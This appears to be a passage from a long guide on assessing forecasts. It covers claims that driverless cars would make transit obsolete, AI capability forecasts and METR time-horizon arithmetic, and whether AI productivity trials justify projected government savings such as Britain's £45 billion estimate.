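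Pollsters also asked the No voters about a plan with no railway and half the tax increase, and 38% of them would still have voted against it. SaintPetersBlog concluded that rail was not the reason the plan failed. The poll doesn't support that conclusion, because the question changed both the rail and the tax, so nobody can tell which of the two the other 62% minded more.

Other evidence also points to the tax. Tom Phillips, who ran the transit authority in nearby Polk County and had just lost a referendum himself, told Creative Loafing Tampa that eight of the nine tax initiatives on the ballot that day had failed by more than 10 percent. SaintPetersBlog's *What's next for public transportation now that Greenlight Pinellas is dead?* pointed out that the Pinellas ballot question named the sales tax in its title. The leading opposition group was called No Tax for Tracks. Its spokeswoman, Barb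 Haselden, told Watts and Schreiner (2014), in *Voters Halt Greenlight Pinellas*, that everyone wanted a better bus system, which is hard to reconcile with Brandes's view that buses were about to become obsolete.

The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. TransitCenter offered no poll or other proof for what it said about Nashville. To decide the vote there, the claim would have had to persuade an even larger share of No voters, and the mayor who championed the plan had resigned two months earlier. Streetsblog USA's *Transit Opponents Fight Ballot Measures With the Language of Tech Futurism* reported on election day in 2016 that opponents in many cities with transit measures were saying that Uber, Lyft and self-driving cars would make buses and trains obsolete. Of the five places it named, Seattle, Los Angeles, Indianapolis and Raleigh voted Yes. Detroit's region voted No by about one percentage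 point, so even a weak argument could have decided the result there.

A poll that asks for people's main reason can also miss an indirect effect. Someone who dislikes a tax may find it easier to oppose by citing future technology, and a forecast may sway legislators or donors, whom a survey of voters leaves out. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to present the driverless-car argument to a random half of a sample and compare their answers with those of the other half. Without such a test, the fairest reading is that taxes decided Pinellas and that the forecast mostly gave opponents another argument.

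### The capacity argument in numbers

Transit's defenders usually answer with Walker's point that cars take up too much space in a dense city. A motorway lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour, or roughly 3,000 people at a typical average of 1.5 per car. The busiest metro lines carry more than 50,000 people an hour in one direction.

Driverless cars might use the lane better. One reader who disputed Walker's 2014 post on Human Transit thought that the number of cars passing through a junction "should easily quadruple" once cars could communicate with each other. In a lane carrying 8,000 cars an hour, one passes every 0.45 seconds. At 65 miles an hour a car covers 13 metres in that time, which leaves a gap of about 8 metres between cars. To sustain that flow, cars would have to keep that spacing all the time, with no human drivers in the lane.

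| One lane or track, one direction | Working | People an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane today | 2,000 cars × 1.5 people | 3,000 |
| Lane with four times the cars | 8,000 × 1.5 | 12,000 |
| The same, with 40% of cars empty | 8,000 × 0.6 × 1.5 | 7,200 |
| The same, with four people in every car | 8,000 × 4 | 32,000 |
| Light rail, a 300-person train every 10 minutes | 6 × 300 | 1,800 |
| One of the busiest metro lines | | more than 50,000 |

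The 40% is TransitCenter's figure for the share of time that for-hire vehicles in Manhattan spent without passengers. TransitCenter predicted in its leaflet that driverless ones would do no better, and *Why, Robot* (Smith 2026) reports a later study which found that driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as ordinary ones. At rush hour, some of the empty cars would be driving out of the city while the full ones drove in, so the loss in the busy direction might be smaller than the table suggests. TransitCenter's own estimate for private vehicles is only 600 to 1,600 people an hour, which is closer to a street with traffic lights than to a motorway.

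To replace buses and trains, a city needs its roads as a whole to carry the people who now use them. It can do this even though a lane with four times the cars still carries less than a quarter as many people as a busy metro line. If a share *s* of rush-hour travellers use transit, moving all of them into cars means multiplying road capacity by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Where half of them use transit, as the reader said was true of his own city centre, the roads would have to carry twice as many people. If automation really quadrupled capacity, it would be enough even where three-quarters of travellers use transit. With 40% of cars empty, it would be enough only where no more than about 58% do.

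Walker's "geometric facts" depend on an engineering estimate of how much closer together driverless cars can drive. He would be right for Manhattan's business district on almost any estimate, because more than three-quarters of rush-hour arrivals there come by transit. In a mid-sized city centre, he is right if automation raises road capacity by half, but may be wrong if it quadruples it. So far there is little reason to expect anything close to that on city streets, where pedestrians need time to cross and most other cars still have human drivers. Cheap, easy rides would also tempt people to travel more, as Walker argued in the passage Streetsblog USA quoted.

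### Where the capacity argument fails

In the table, the light railway carries fewer people than one ordinary motorway lane. A train has a large advantage in space only if it is full and frequent, and in a spread-out county it may be neither. In 2014 Walker wrote that driverless taxis "could certainly replace transit" in places too thinly populated to fill buses, if the pricing were right. He also thought this change would help transit agencies, which could then concentrate on their busiest routes.

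In a comment on Human Transit's *Should Transit Agencies Panic?* (2018), a reader calling himself albaby wrote that only about 4% of trips in Austin, Texas, and 8% in New Orleans were by transit. By the formula above, the roads would need 4% and 9% more capacity to absorb them all. He suggested that a city could pay for poor residents' rides in driverless taxis instead of running buses, much as food stamps let people shop in ordinary supermarkets.

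Another reader, an Austin resident called Novacek, answered that citywide averages hide crowded streets. Guadalupe Street carried about 30,000 vehicles a day, and Novacek counted about 7,000 people getting on or off buses at its four busiest stops. If each of them had travelled alone by car, traffic on the street would have risen by up to 23%. Both readers were anonymous, but Novacek linked to the transit agency's data. The two readers' figures are compatible, because robotaxis could replace most of Austin's bus routes while making traffic on its busiest street much worse.

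Automation would also cut the cost of running buses, since drivers' wages are a large part of it. King County Metro, Seattle's bus agency, mentioned automated buses in its 20-year plan in 2016. Comparing future robotaxis with today's buses leaves out the effect of automation on buses.

### Driverless taxis did arrive

Some forecasts by critics of driverless cars have also failed. TransitCenter wrote in 2018 that autonomous vehicles "do not yet exist" and might never get beyond testing. As late as 2024, *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* called self-driving perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology and said safe and reliable driverless cars were not imminent. Waymo was already selling 50,000 rides a week in May of that year.

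Waymo's weekly rides then passed 250,000 in April 2025 and reached 500,000 in early 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In late 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated 550,000 to 700,000 weekly rides with a fleet of 4,488 cars, or roughly 18 to 22 rides per car per day. New York's subway still carries several times as many people on a weekday as Waymo does in a week.

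The cars also seem to be safer than human drivers. In Waymo's own comparisons, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in that result, so a comparison by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

Freeways have been harder. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling its driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in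 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its service on city streets continued.

Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy, argued in 2018 that the word "autonomous" hides how much self-driving cars depend on roads, rules and other people. A construction zone changes the road overnight, and a police officer directing traffic overrides the usual rules. Stilgoe also collected the industry's promises, including two that were years too early. Musk said in 2015 that self-driving was almost a solved problem, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2017 that the vision could be realised "right now".

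The opponents of transit were therefore right about capability, at least for city streets in good weather. Forecasts of when it would arrive have a mixed record. Sven Beiker, who ran Stanford University's centre for automotive research, told Morris in 2014 that networks of small driverless vehicles would serve dense city centres within the decade, which did not happen. He expected highway driving to take more than 15 years, but Waymo did it sooner and then had to stop. Brandes, who forecast 15 or 20 years, was more cautious than Beiker about city driving and looks more accurate.

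Brandes's argument assumed that the new cars would serve people who would otherwise have used buses and trains, which was wrong, or at least too early. *The “Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete” Argument* (Walker, 2026) still begins with the shortage of space, on suburban freeways as well as in dense cities, but adds objections about price and place. A Waymo ride costs about as much as an Uber or a little more. Snow is still a problem, and small towns and rural areas, where a driverless taxi would help isolated people most, seem likely to be served last because the companies want the high demand of big cities. Walker also cites an estimate by the news site *Electrek* that a Tesla robotaxi in New York would cost about $0.66 a mile, against $0.34 for transit. Someone travelling 20 miles a day for 250 days a year would pay $3,300 instead of $1,700.

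Walker is a transit consultant, so he has a professional interest in the answer. His comparison also leaves out the bus subsidy. A passenger on a nearly empty suburban bus may cost taxpayers far more than the fare, and a city could spend that money on robotaxi rides instead. Robotaxi prices could also fall quickly now that several companies are competing. But no city could have planned on those lower prices in 2014, and none can buy rides at them yet.

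Waymo has started to treat transit as a partner in the Bay Area, where in September 2026 it offered a discount to customers who also ride transit (Rudick 2026, *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program*). Steinocher, the Greenlight campaigner, had predicted something close to this, with driverless cars taking people to and from the train. Local advocates thought the discount could do some good for regional rail but was no substitute for good bus service.

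### Why transport forecasts go wrong

In the 1990s, Dutch officials wanted to know whether computers and telecommunications would reduce traffic, so they asked about earlier transport forecasts that had failed. Geels and Smit's *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer* (1997), written for the transport ministry, compared old predictions with what had happened. Their later article, *Failed technology futures* (2000), identified seven pitfalls. One was assuming that a new technology simply replaces an old one, when the two often grow side by side. Another was assuming that people would keep making the same journeys for the same reasons. Forecasters had expected working and shopping from home to reduce traffic, but had not asked what people would do with the time they saved.

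Both mistakes appear in the case against light rail. Mistele assumed that packing cars more tightly would clear the roads, without allowing for new traffic to fill the space. New York opened its first subway line in 1904, just as the Ford Motor Company was starting to sell cars, and Seattle Weekly's columnist pointed out that the city ended up needing both the subway and cars.

Geels and Smit also argued that sweeping promises naturally give way to modest ones as a technology develops, because the early promises help win the support that gets development started. If a planner hears that a technology will "transform" travel, it is therefore probably at an early stage, and the planner can expect a smaller claim later. This is no reason to dismiss the technology, as Waymo's growth shows.

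Regional planners mostly dealt with the uncertainty by leaving driverless cars out of their plans. The National League of Cities found in 2015 that only 6% of large American cities' transport plans considered the cars' effects, while half recommended building new highways. Erick Guerra, a planning scholar, found that planners in the 25 largest metropolitan areas knew about the technology but thought it too uncertain to affect their choice of which projects to fund. The Seattle startup Scout.ai called such omissions "gross civic negligence" at worst. That was too harsh, because nobody could estimate the technology's effects, but planners writing plans that ran to 2040 could at least have asked which projects would still be worth building if the cars came.

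That question applies to roads as much as to railways. The blogger Shane Phillips, whom Streetsblog LA quoted, jokingly applied Brandes's forecast to roads and parking. If driverless cars can drive closer together, the county should stop building roads at once, and if they never need to park, it should stop requiring parking spaces in new buildings. This is still a good test, because someone who uses a forecast against trains but ignores it when voting on highways probably opposes trains for some other reason.

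### The Bay Area's vote in 2026

The same dispute has returned now that people can ride in self-driving cars. In September 2026 Walker responded to a social-media post by someone who appeared to work on Tesla's self-driving technology, and reported increasingly explicit calls in the United States and Canada to let public transport wither. Walker thought many people would easily believe the post because they live in suburbs, see mostly empty buses and have enjoyed a robotaxi ride.

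Seven weeks later the Bay Area, where robotaxis are now an everyday sight, voted on Measure RTM, which raised the sales tax by half a cent, or a full cent in San Francisco, for 14 years. *Measure RTM in the Bay Area* (Walker, 2026) lists the reasons American transit agencies are short of money as the loss of commuters since the pandemic, the rising cost of drivers and security, and old railways that need repair, and does not include robotaxis. Without the tax, the regional railway BART would have cut trains to one every 30 minutes on some of its busiest sections, and planned to close its least-used lines in the summer of 2027.

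The measure passed with 63.2% of the vote, according to *How the Bay Area voted on Measure RTM* (Mautner, 2026). San Francisco, which has many robotaxis, gave it 79.2%, and the precincts that voted No clustered in the outer suburbs. This fits Walker's view that cars cannot replace transit in dense places, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people vote for services they use. Nationally, 22 of 27 transit measures passed that day, according to *Bay Area transit election wins reflect national support for transit funding* (Chinn, 2026). Working robotaxis have evidently not turned American voters against paying for buses and trains.

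If the measure had failed, robotaxis could not have filled the gap in time. BART carries more than 150,000 trips on a weekday, while Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week nationwide, or about 71,000 a day. Many BART passengers travel under the Bay between Oakland and San Francisco. By road they would have to cross it on a freeway bridge, and two weeks after the vote Waymo's cars were no longer driving on freeways.

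## Check the forecast of what AI will be able to do

People on both sides of the driverless-car dispute got dates wrong, and AI forecasts in general have an equally mixed record. Still, capability is usually the easiest of the five premises to check, because someone can run a test. An assessor can check a forecast in four steps.

1. Write down the task, the standard of success and the date.
2. Separate what someone has measured from what the forecaster has extrapolated.
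3. Look up how the forecaster's earlier forecasts turned out, and what the forecaster gains from this one.
4. Find similar forecasts from the past and see how far out they were.

After the first step, the invented minister's claim about benefit decisions might read: "By December 2028 an AI system, working from the same files as a caseworker, will decide new claims, and tribunals will overturn its decisions no more often than caseworkers' decisions." The standard is the hardest part to write, because the minister has to choose between matching the average caseworker and matching the best one, and say whether the system may pass difficult claims to a person.

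### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to the fuller version in Inside Story, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and said there were already plenty of radiologists. Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and one has held up better than the other.

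The prediction came close for mammograms. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two forms of breast-cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

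So by Hinton's later date, radiologists using AI had improved on the standard practice of two expert readers. But a radiologist still looked at every image, so the researchers did not test AI alone.

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which doesn't suggest a surplus. US radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have cut the supply of new ones from about 2021. Hinton has since told the *New York Times* that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed of change, though not its direction (summarised in The Decoder's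 *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). He had based advice about a whole occupation on a forecast about one of its tasks.

Some people may have taken the advice. A doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. This is an anecdote, but it shows how a forecast can do harm before its target date.

Critics of the forecast sometimes stretch the evidence too. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) counters Hinton's remark by citing a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists take the images and radiologists interpret them, so the shortage is little evidence of whether Hinton was right. Jones and his co-author also run training programmes for such jobs.

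### Mathematics arrived early

In the year of Hinton's remark, Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The median answer gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals by about 2060. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of computation, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The survey question also required AI to do such work routinely and to come up with the theorems itself, so on a strict reading AI may not have met the standard yet, but the researchers' date still looks decades too late.

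Professional forecasters did no better. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a group of them to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50% (Steinhardt, *AI Forecasting*, 2022).

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens,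 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On this question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the specialists 0.84.

One bad score is weak evidence, since 2% events do sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated AI's progress on other tests. The superforecasters had earned their reputations largely on political and economic questions, and a good record there evidently did not carry over to AI. The forecasts that count most in a forecaster's record are therefore those with dates attached, about the same kind of question as the one being assessed.

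### Working with METR's time horizons

Many arguments about future AI now rely on time horizons, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, then runs each AI system several times on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time and finds where that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the system itself usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

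Early in 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about one hour, and METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 27 hours, almost five doublings, in late 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

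The extrapolated figure is 27 hours × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months). After a year, a 3.6-month doubling time gives 27 × 2^(12 ÷ 3.6), or about 270 hours, and the older seven-month doubling time gives 27 × 2^(12 ÷ 7), or about 90 hours.

| Months from November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 | 270 hours | 90 hours |
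| 24 | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |

The 27-hour figure is the only measurement in the table. The other figures depend on which past rate continues, and after two years the two columns differ by a factor of more than nine. A minister who cites the left-hand column to support a 2028 budget needs a reason to think the faster rate will last that long.

The measurement has a margin of error too. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most human times in the new set are also estimates. The new horizon is 27 hours, which is about three and a half working days rather than the week in the title. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of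 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If the same margin applied to the 27-hour figure, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, though, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. For a plan that runs several years ahead, the growth rate therefore matters far more than the exact starting point.

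Equal percentage increases in an AI system's time horizon may also not require equal improvements in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Growing from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than growing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises at a close to regular rate with task length, so the recent growth is better evidence than the growth of 2023 and 2024.

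Even forecasters who know the measure well can make large errors. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. Within weeks a new model measured about 12 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is far closer to her January guess. She had warned that METR might struggle to write tasks hard enough to measure the best models, so the new figure may be too low. But the 12-hour estimate that changed her mind had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for such a large revision.

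### What 270 hours would leave open

A 50% success rate is far too low for deciding benefit claims. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. METR's curve has a simple form: if *h* is the horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*), where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply a *k* of about 0.8. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had the same *k*, it would have these horizons at higher success rates:

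| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 95% | 45 minutes |
| 99% | 6 minutes |

The last row is a rough illustration, because nobody has enough data to measure the curve at that success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Still, someone planning to use AI for work that must nearly always be right should ask for the horizon at the success rate the work requires, rather than quote the headline figure.

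The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks with very different results. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agency could safely use such a system for claims in the first third if it could identify them beforehand, but otherwise it would have to check every claim.

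METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and computers can check the answers. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It likens the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check.

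METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing evaluations for METR's own researchers. The researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best recent model was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are not yet enough such tasks to calculate a trend or a doubling time for judgment.

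Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their staff gave to AI. He calculated that, at 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times longer than those AI managed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. The exact ratios depend on how he converted one measure into another, and he discusses the objections that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be ahead of both firms. OpenAI also says that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so there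 is a gap, though its size is uncertain.

### Reference classes, and why AI has several

The fourth step has an established method called reference-class forecasting. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, developed it from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people who plan a project concentrate on its details and underestimate its cost and duration. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how far their results departed from the plans, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. In 2004, for example, British transport guidance told planners to add 57% to a railway's estimated cost if they wanted to keep the risk of exceeding the budget to one in five.

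An early use of the method was for the Edinburgh tram. Its promoters estimated a cost of £320 million, which the method raised to £400 million. The tram opened in 2014, on a shorter route than planned, at a cost of £776 million. The adjustment was in the right direction but much too small.

When a forecast is about a new technology, the hard part is choosing which past forecasts to compare it with. The claim that AI will decide benefits by 2028 resembles Hinton's forecast for radiology and the missed deadlines for driverless cars, which suggests the date is too early. But it also resembles the forecasts for MATH and the Olympiad, which suggest AI could get there before 2028, so people can pick the comparison that gives the answer they want.

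An assessor can reduce this problem by finding a separate group of past forecasts for each premise. For capability on tasks with checkable answers, the closest precedents are forecasts of test scores, which since 2021 have mostly predicted progress later than it happened. For adoption across an occupation, the closest are forecasts of workers being replaced, which have mostly predicted replacement too early. The minister may therefore be too cautious about what AI will be able to do by 2028 and too confident about what the agency will be doing with it. Both groups are small, and people remember the most spectacular misses, so the groups are a better guide to the direction of the likely error than to its size. Relying on them also assumes that progress will continue much as before, which is doubtful when METR's doubling time has halved.

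### Signs of a weak forecast

A forecast without a date can't be proved wrong. A forecast whose date keeps moving is harder to judge, because forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something new. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined decades of predictions of human-level AI and found that people tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. This suggests that the date depends more on the forecaster than on the evidence.

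The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised its dates more informatively. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In the scenario, the best score on a standard coding test reached 85% by the end of August 2025, but the actual figure was about 75%. One of the group's forecasters later gave an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. In November 2026 the whole group moved its forecast to some point in 2027, because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The forecast may be wrong, and Naam's figures count against it, but readers can check the evidence behind the change.

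A forecast is also weaker if it relies on a benchmark unlike the job, such as a coding score used to support a claim about social work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A forecaster may also present a demonstration as if it showed how often a system is right. Suppose a vendor shows the benefits agency five claims, and the system decides all five correctly. A system that is right only 55% of the time would do that in about one demonstration in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five successes can't rule out a very poor system. To rule out anything worse than 99% accuracy with the same confidence, the agency would need about 300 correct decisions in a row, on claims it had picked at random itself.

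Sceptics make a similar mistake when they rely on out-of-date test results. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a system tested a year ago had about a tenth of the horizon of today's systems. If they double every seven months, it had less than a third. A critic who wants to cite a chatbot's 2024 mistake in a 2026 budget debate should first put the same question to a current system.

Sceptics also tend to redefine the goal once AI has met it. Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979, crediting the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Sometimes a new goal is justified, because a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. METR had good reason to change its tasks, because the best models could already do most of the old ones. It published the old and new results side by side, so anyone could see how much of the change in results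 came from the tasks. A sceptic who raises the standard after AI has met it can be equally open by first conceding that the earlier forecast was wrong.

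## Check whether the capability would produce the promised result

An AI system can do well in every test and still not save a government any money. Politicians usually support the claim that it will by multiplying the time saved in a trial by a number of staff and a salary. This calculation leaves out several steps between a faster task and a smaller budget, and some of the gain can be lost at each step.

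### From a faster letter to a smaller budget

Suppose the invented benefits agency employs 100 caseworkers at £40,000 a year each, or £4 million in all. They spend 30% of their time writing decision letters, and an AI assistant cuts the time per letter by 40%.

| Step | What happens in the agency | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Task done faster | Letters take 40% less time, which is worth 12 posts | A timed comparison with and without AI, including the time spent checking drafts |
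| Hours freed | The assistant can't read the files behind a quarter of the letters, which leaves 9 posts' worth | Usage logs and workload records for the whole office, including any extra claims |
| Hours used well | A third of the freed time comes in gaps of a few minutes, which leaves 6 posts' worth | Claims decided per week, and the error rate |
| Money saved or service improved | Managers leave 6 posts empty, or keep the staff and shorten the queue | The agency's accounts, or its waiting times |

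Leaving six posts empty saves £240,000. If licences, training and support cost £60,000, the agency is £180,000 better off, or 4.5% of its wage bill. Multiplying the first row by the salary would have given £480,000. These numbers are invented, and a good manager might lose much less of the initial saving. But the agency can use the six posts' worth of time only once, so if it promises both a smaller budget and a shorter queue, it is counting the same hours twice.

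*State of digital government review* (2025), published by DSIT, Britain's since-abolished science and technology department, contains an example of the third step. The Home Office and the driver-licensing agency built a service that shows police officers a driver's licence photo on a handheld device. Forty-one forces use it, roadside checks are up to 66% faster, and officers have saved more than 500,000 hours. Even if they saved all those hours in one year, that would equal only about 300 full-time officers, or seven or eight per force. The time also comes in fragments spread over many traffic stops, so no chief constable could cut a post because of it. Officers and drivers still benefit, so it should be defended as a service improvement.

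### What trials of AI assistants have measured

Most of the evidence concerns the first step. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, for their daily work. The Government Digital Service, which ran the trial, reports in its *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. The framework, which guides officials writing business cases, equates this to giving 1,130 people a full year back, but omits that staff estimated the saving themselves in a survey and were not timed.

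In the French trial, savings on writing and summarising came to two hours a week for each person in the imaginary office of 18, which is also about 6% of working time.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot, with 1,000 licences, over roughly the same months as the larger trial. Its 2025 report found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, though the evaluators had collected little data on that question. In observed tasks, staff with Copilot wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better than staff without it. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. An average of minutes saved would hide these differences between tasks and count the faster but worse slides as a gain.

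People can also be wrong about whether they saved time. In 2025 METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

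This trial doesn't show that the civil servants were wrong about their 26 minutes. Sixteen programmers working on familiar code are a small and unusual group, and drafting a routine email is a different job. But the programmers' mistake was larger than the whole saving the civil servants reported, so a ministry shouldn't base a budget on a survey answer when it could have timed people.

Other timed studies have found large gains. The Government Digital Service's framework cites one in which people using ChatGPT wrote business documents in 17 minutes instead of 27, and the documents were better. In another, customer-support agents with an AI tool handled 14% more inquiries an hour. The least skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most skilled hardly improved. In a third, programmers with an AI tool finished a set task in 1.2 hours instead of 2.7. METR's developers probably got different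 results because AI tools are better suited to a self-contained exercise than to a large project that the developer already knows well.

Before applying a trial's result to a whole department, an assessor should find out who took part and what they did. Volunteers may be keener on the tool than the colleagues who will get it next. Without a comparison group, a trial can't distinguish the tool's effect from that of a quiet month. If the researchers chose tasks that suit AI, the percentage saved applies only to the time staff spend on such tasks. For someone who spends a tenth of the week writing documents, the 37% saving on documents is less than 4% of the week.

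### How Britain reached £45 billion

In January 2025 DSIT estimated that "full potential digitisation" of public services could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, called it "a £45bn jackpot". According to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), which reproduces a written answer to a parliamentary question, the estimate has three parts:

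- £36 billion from automating routine tasks
- £4 billion from moving services online
- £6 billion from reducing fraud through digital checks

These add up to £46 billion, of which £36 billion depends on staff working faster. That is 15% of the 2022–23 public sector wage bill of £240 billion, which includes the pay of nurses, teachers and soldiers. If all public sector staff saved the 6% of their time that Copilot users reported, the time would be worth about £14 billion.

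The committee of MPs that scrutinises science and technology asked how the savings had been estimated, and Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, replied by letter on 10 April 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, she explained that officials had scaled up an earlier analysis to the entire public sector. The £36 billion was the cautious end of a range that went up to £72 billion. The savings had no specific timeframe, and the government still had to work out what they would cost to achieve.

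Replacing £36 billion with £72 billion raises the total from £46 billion to £82 billion. Britain's public spending is roughly £1.2 trillion a year, so these totals are about 4% and 7% of it, the range DSIT had published. Both ends of the range describe what full digitisation could bring, so the real saving could be well below the "lower" estimate, or nothing, if departments do not carry out the work.

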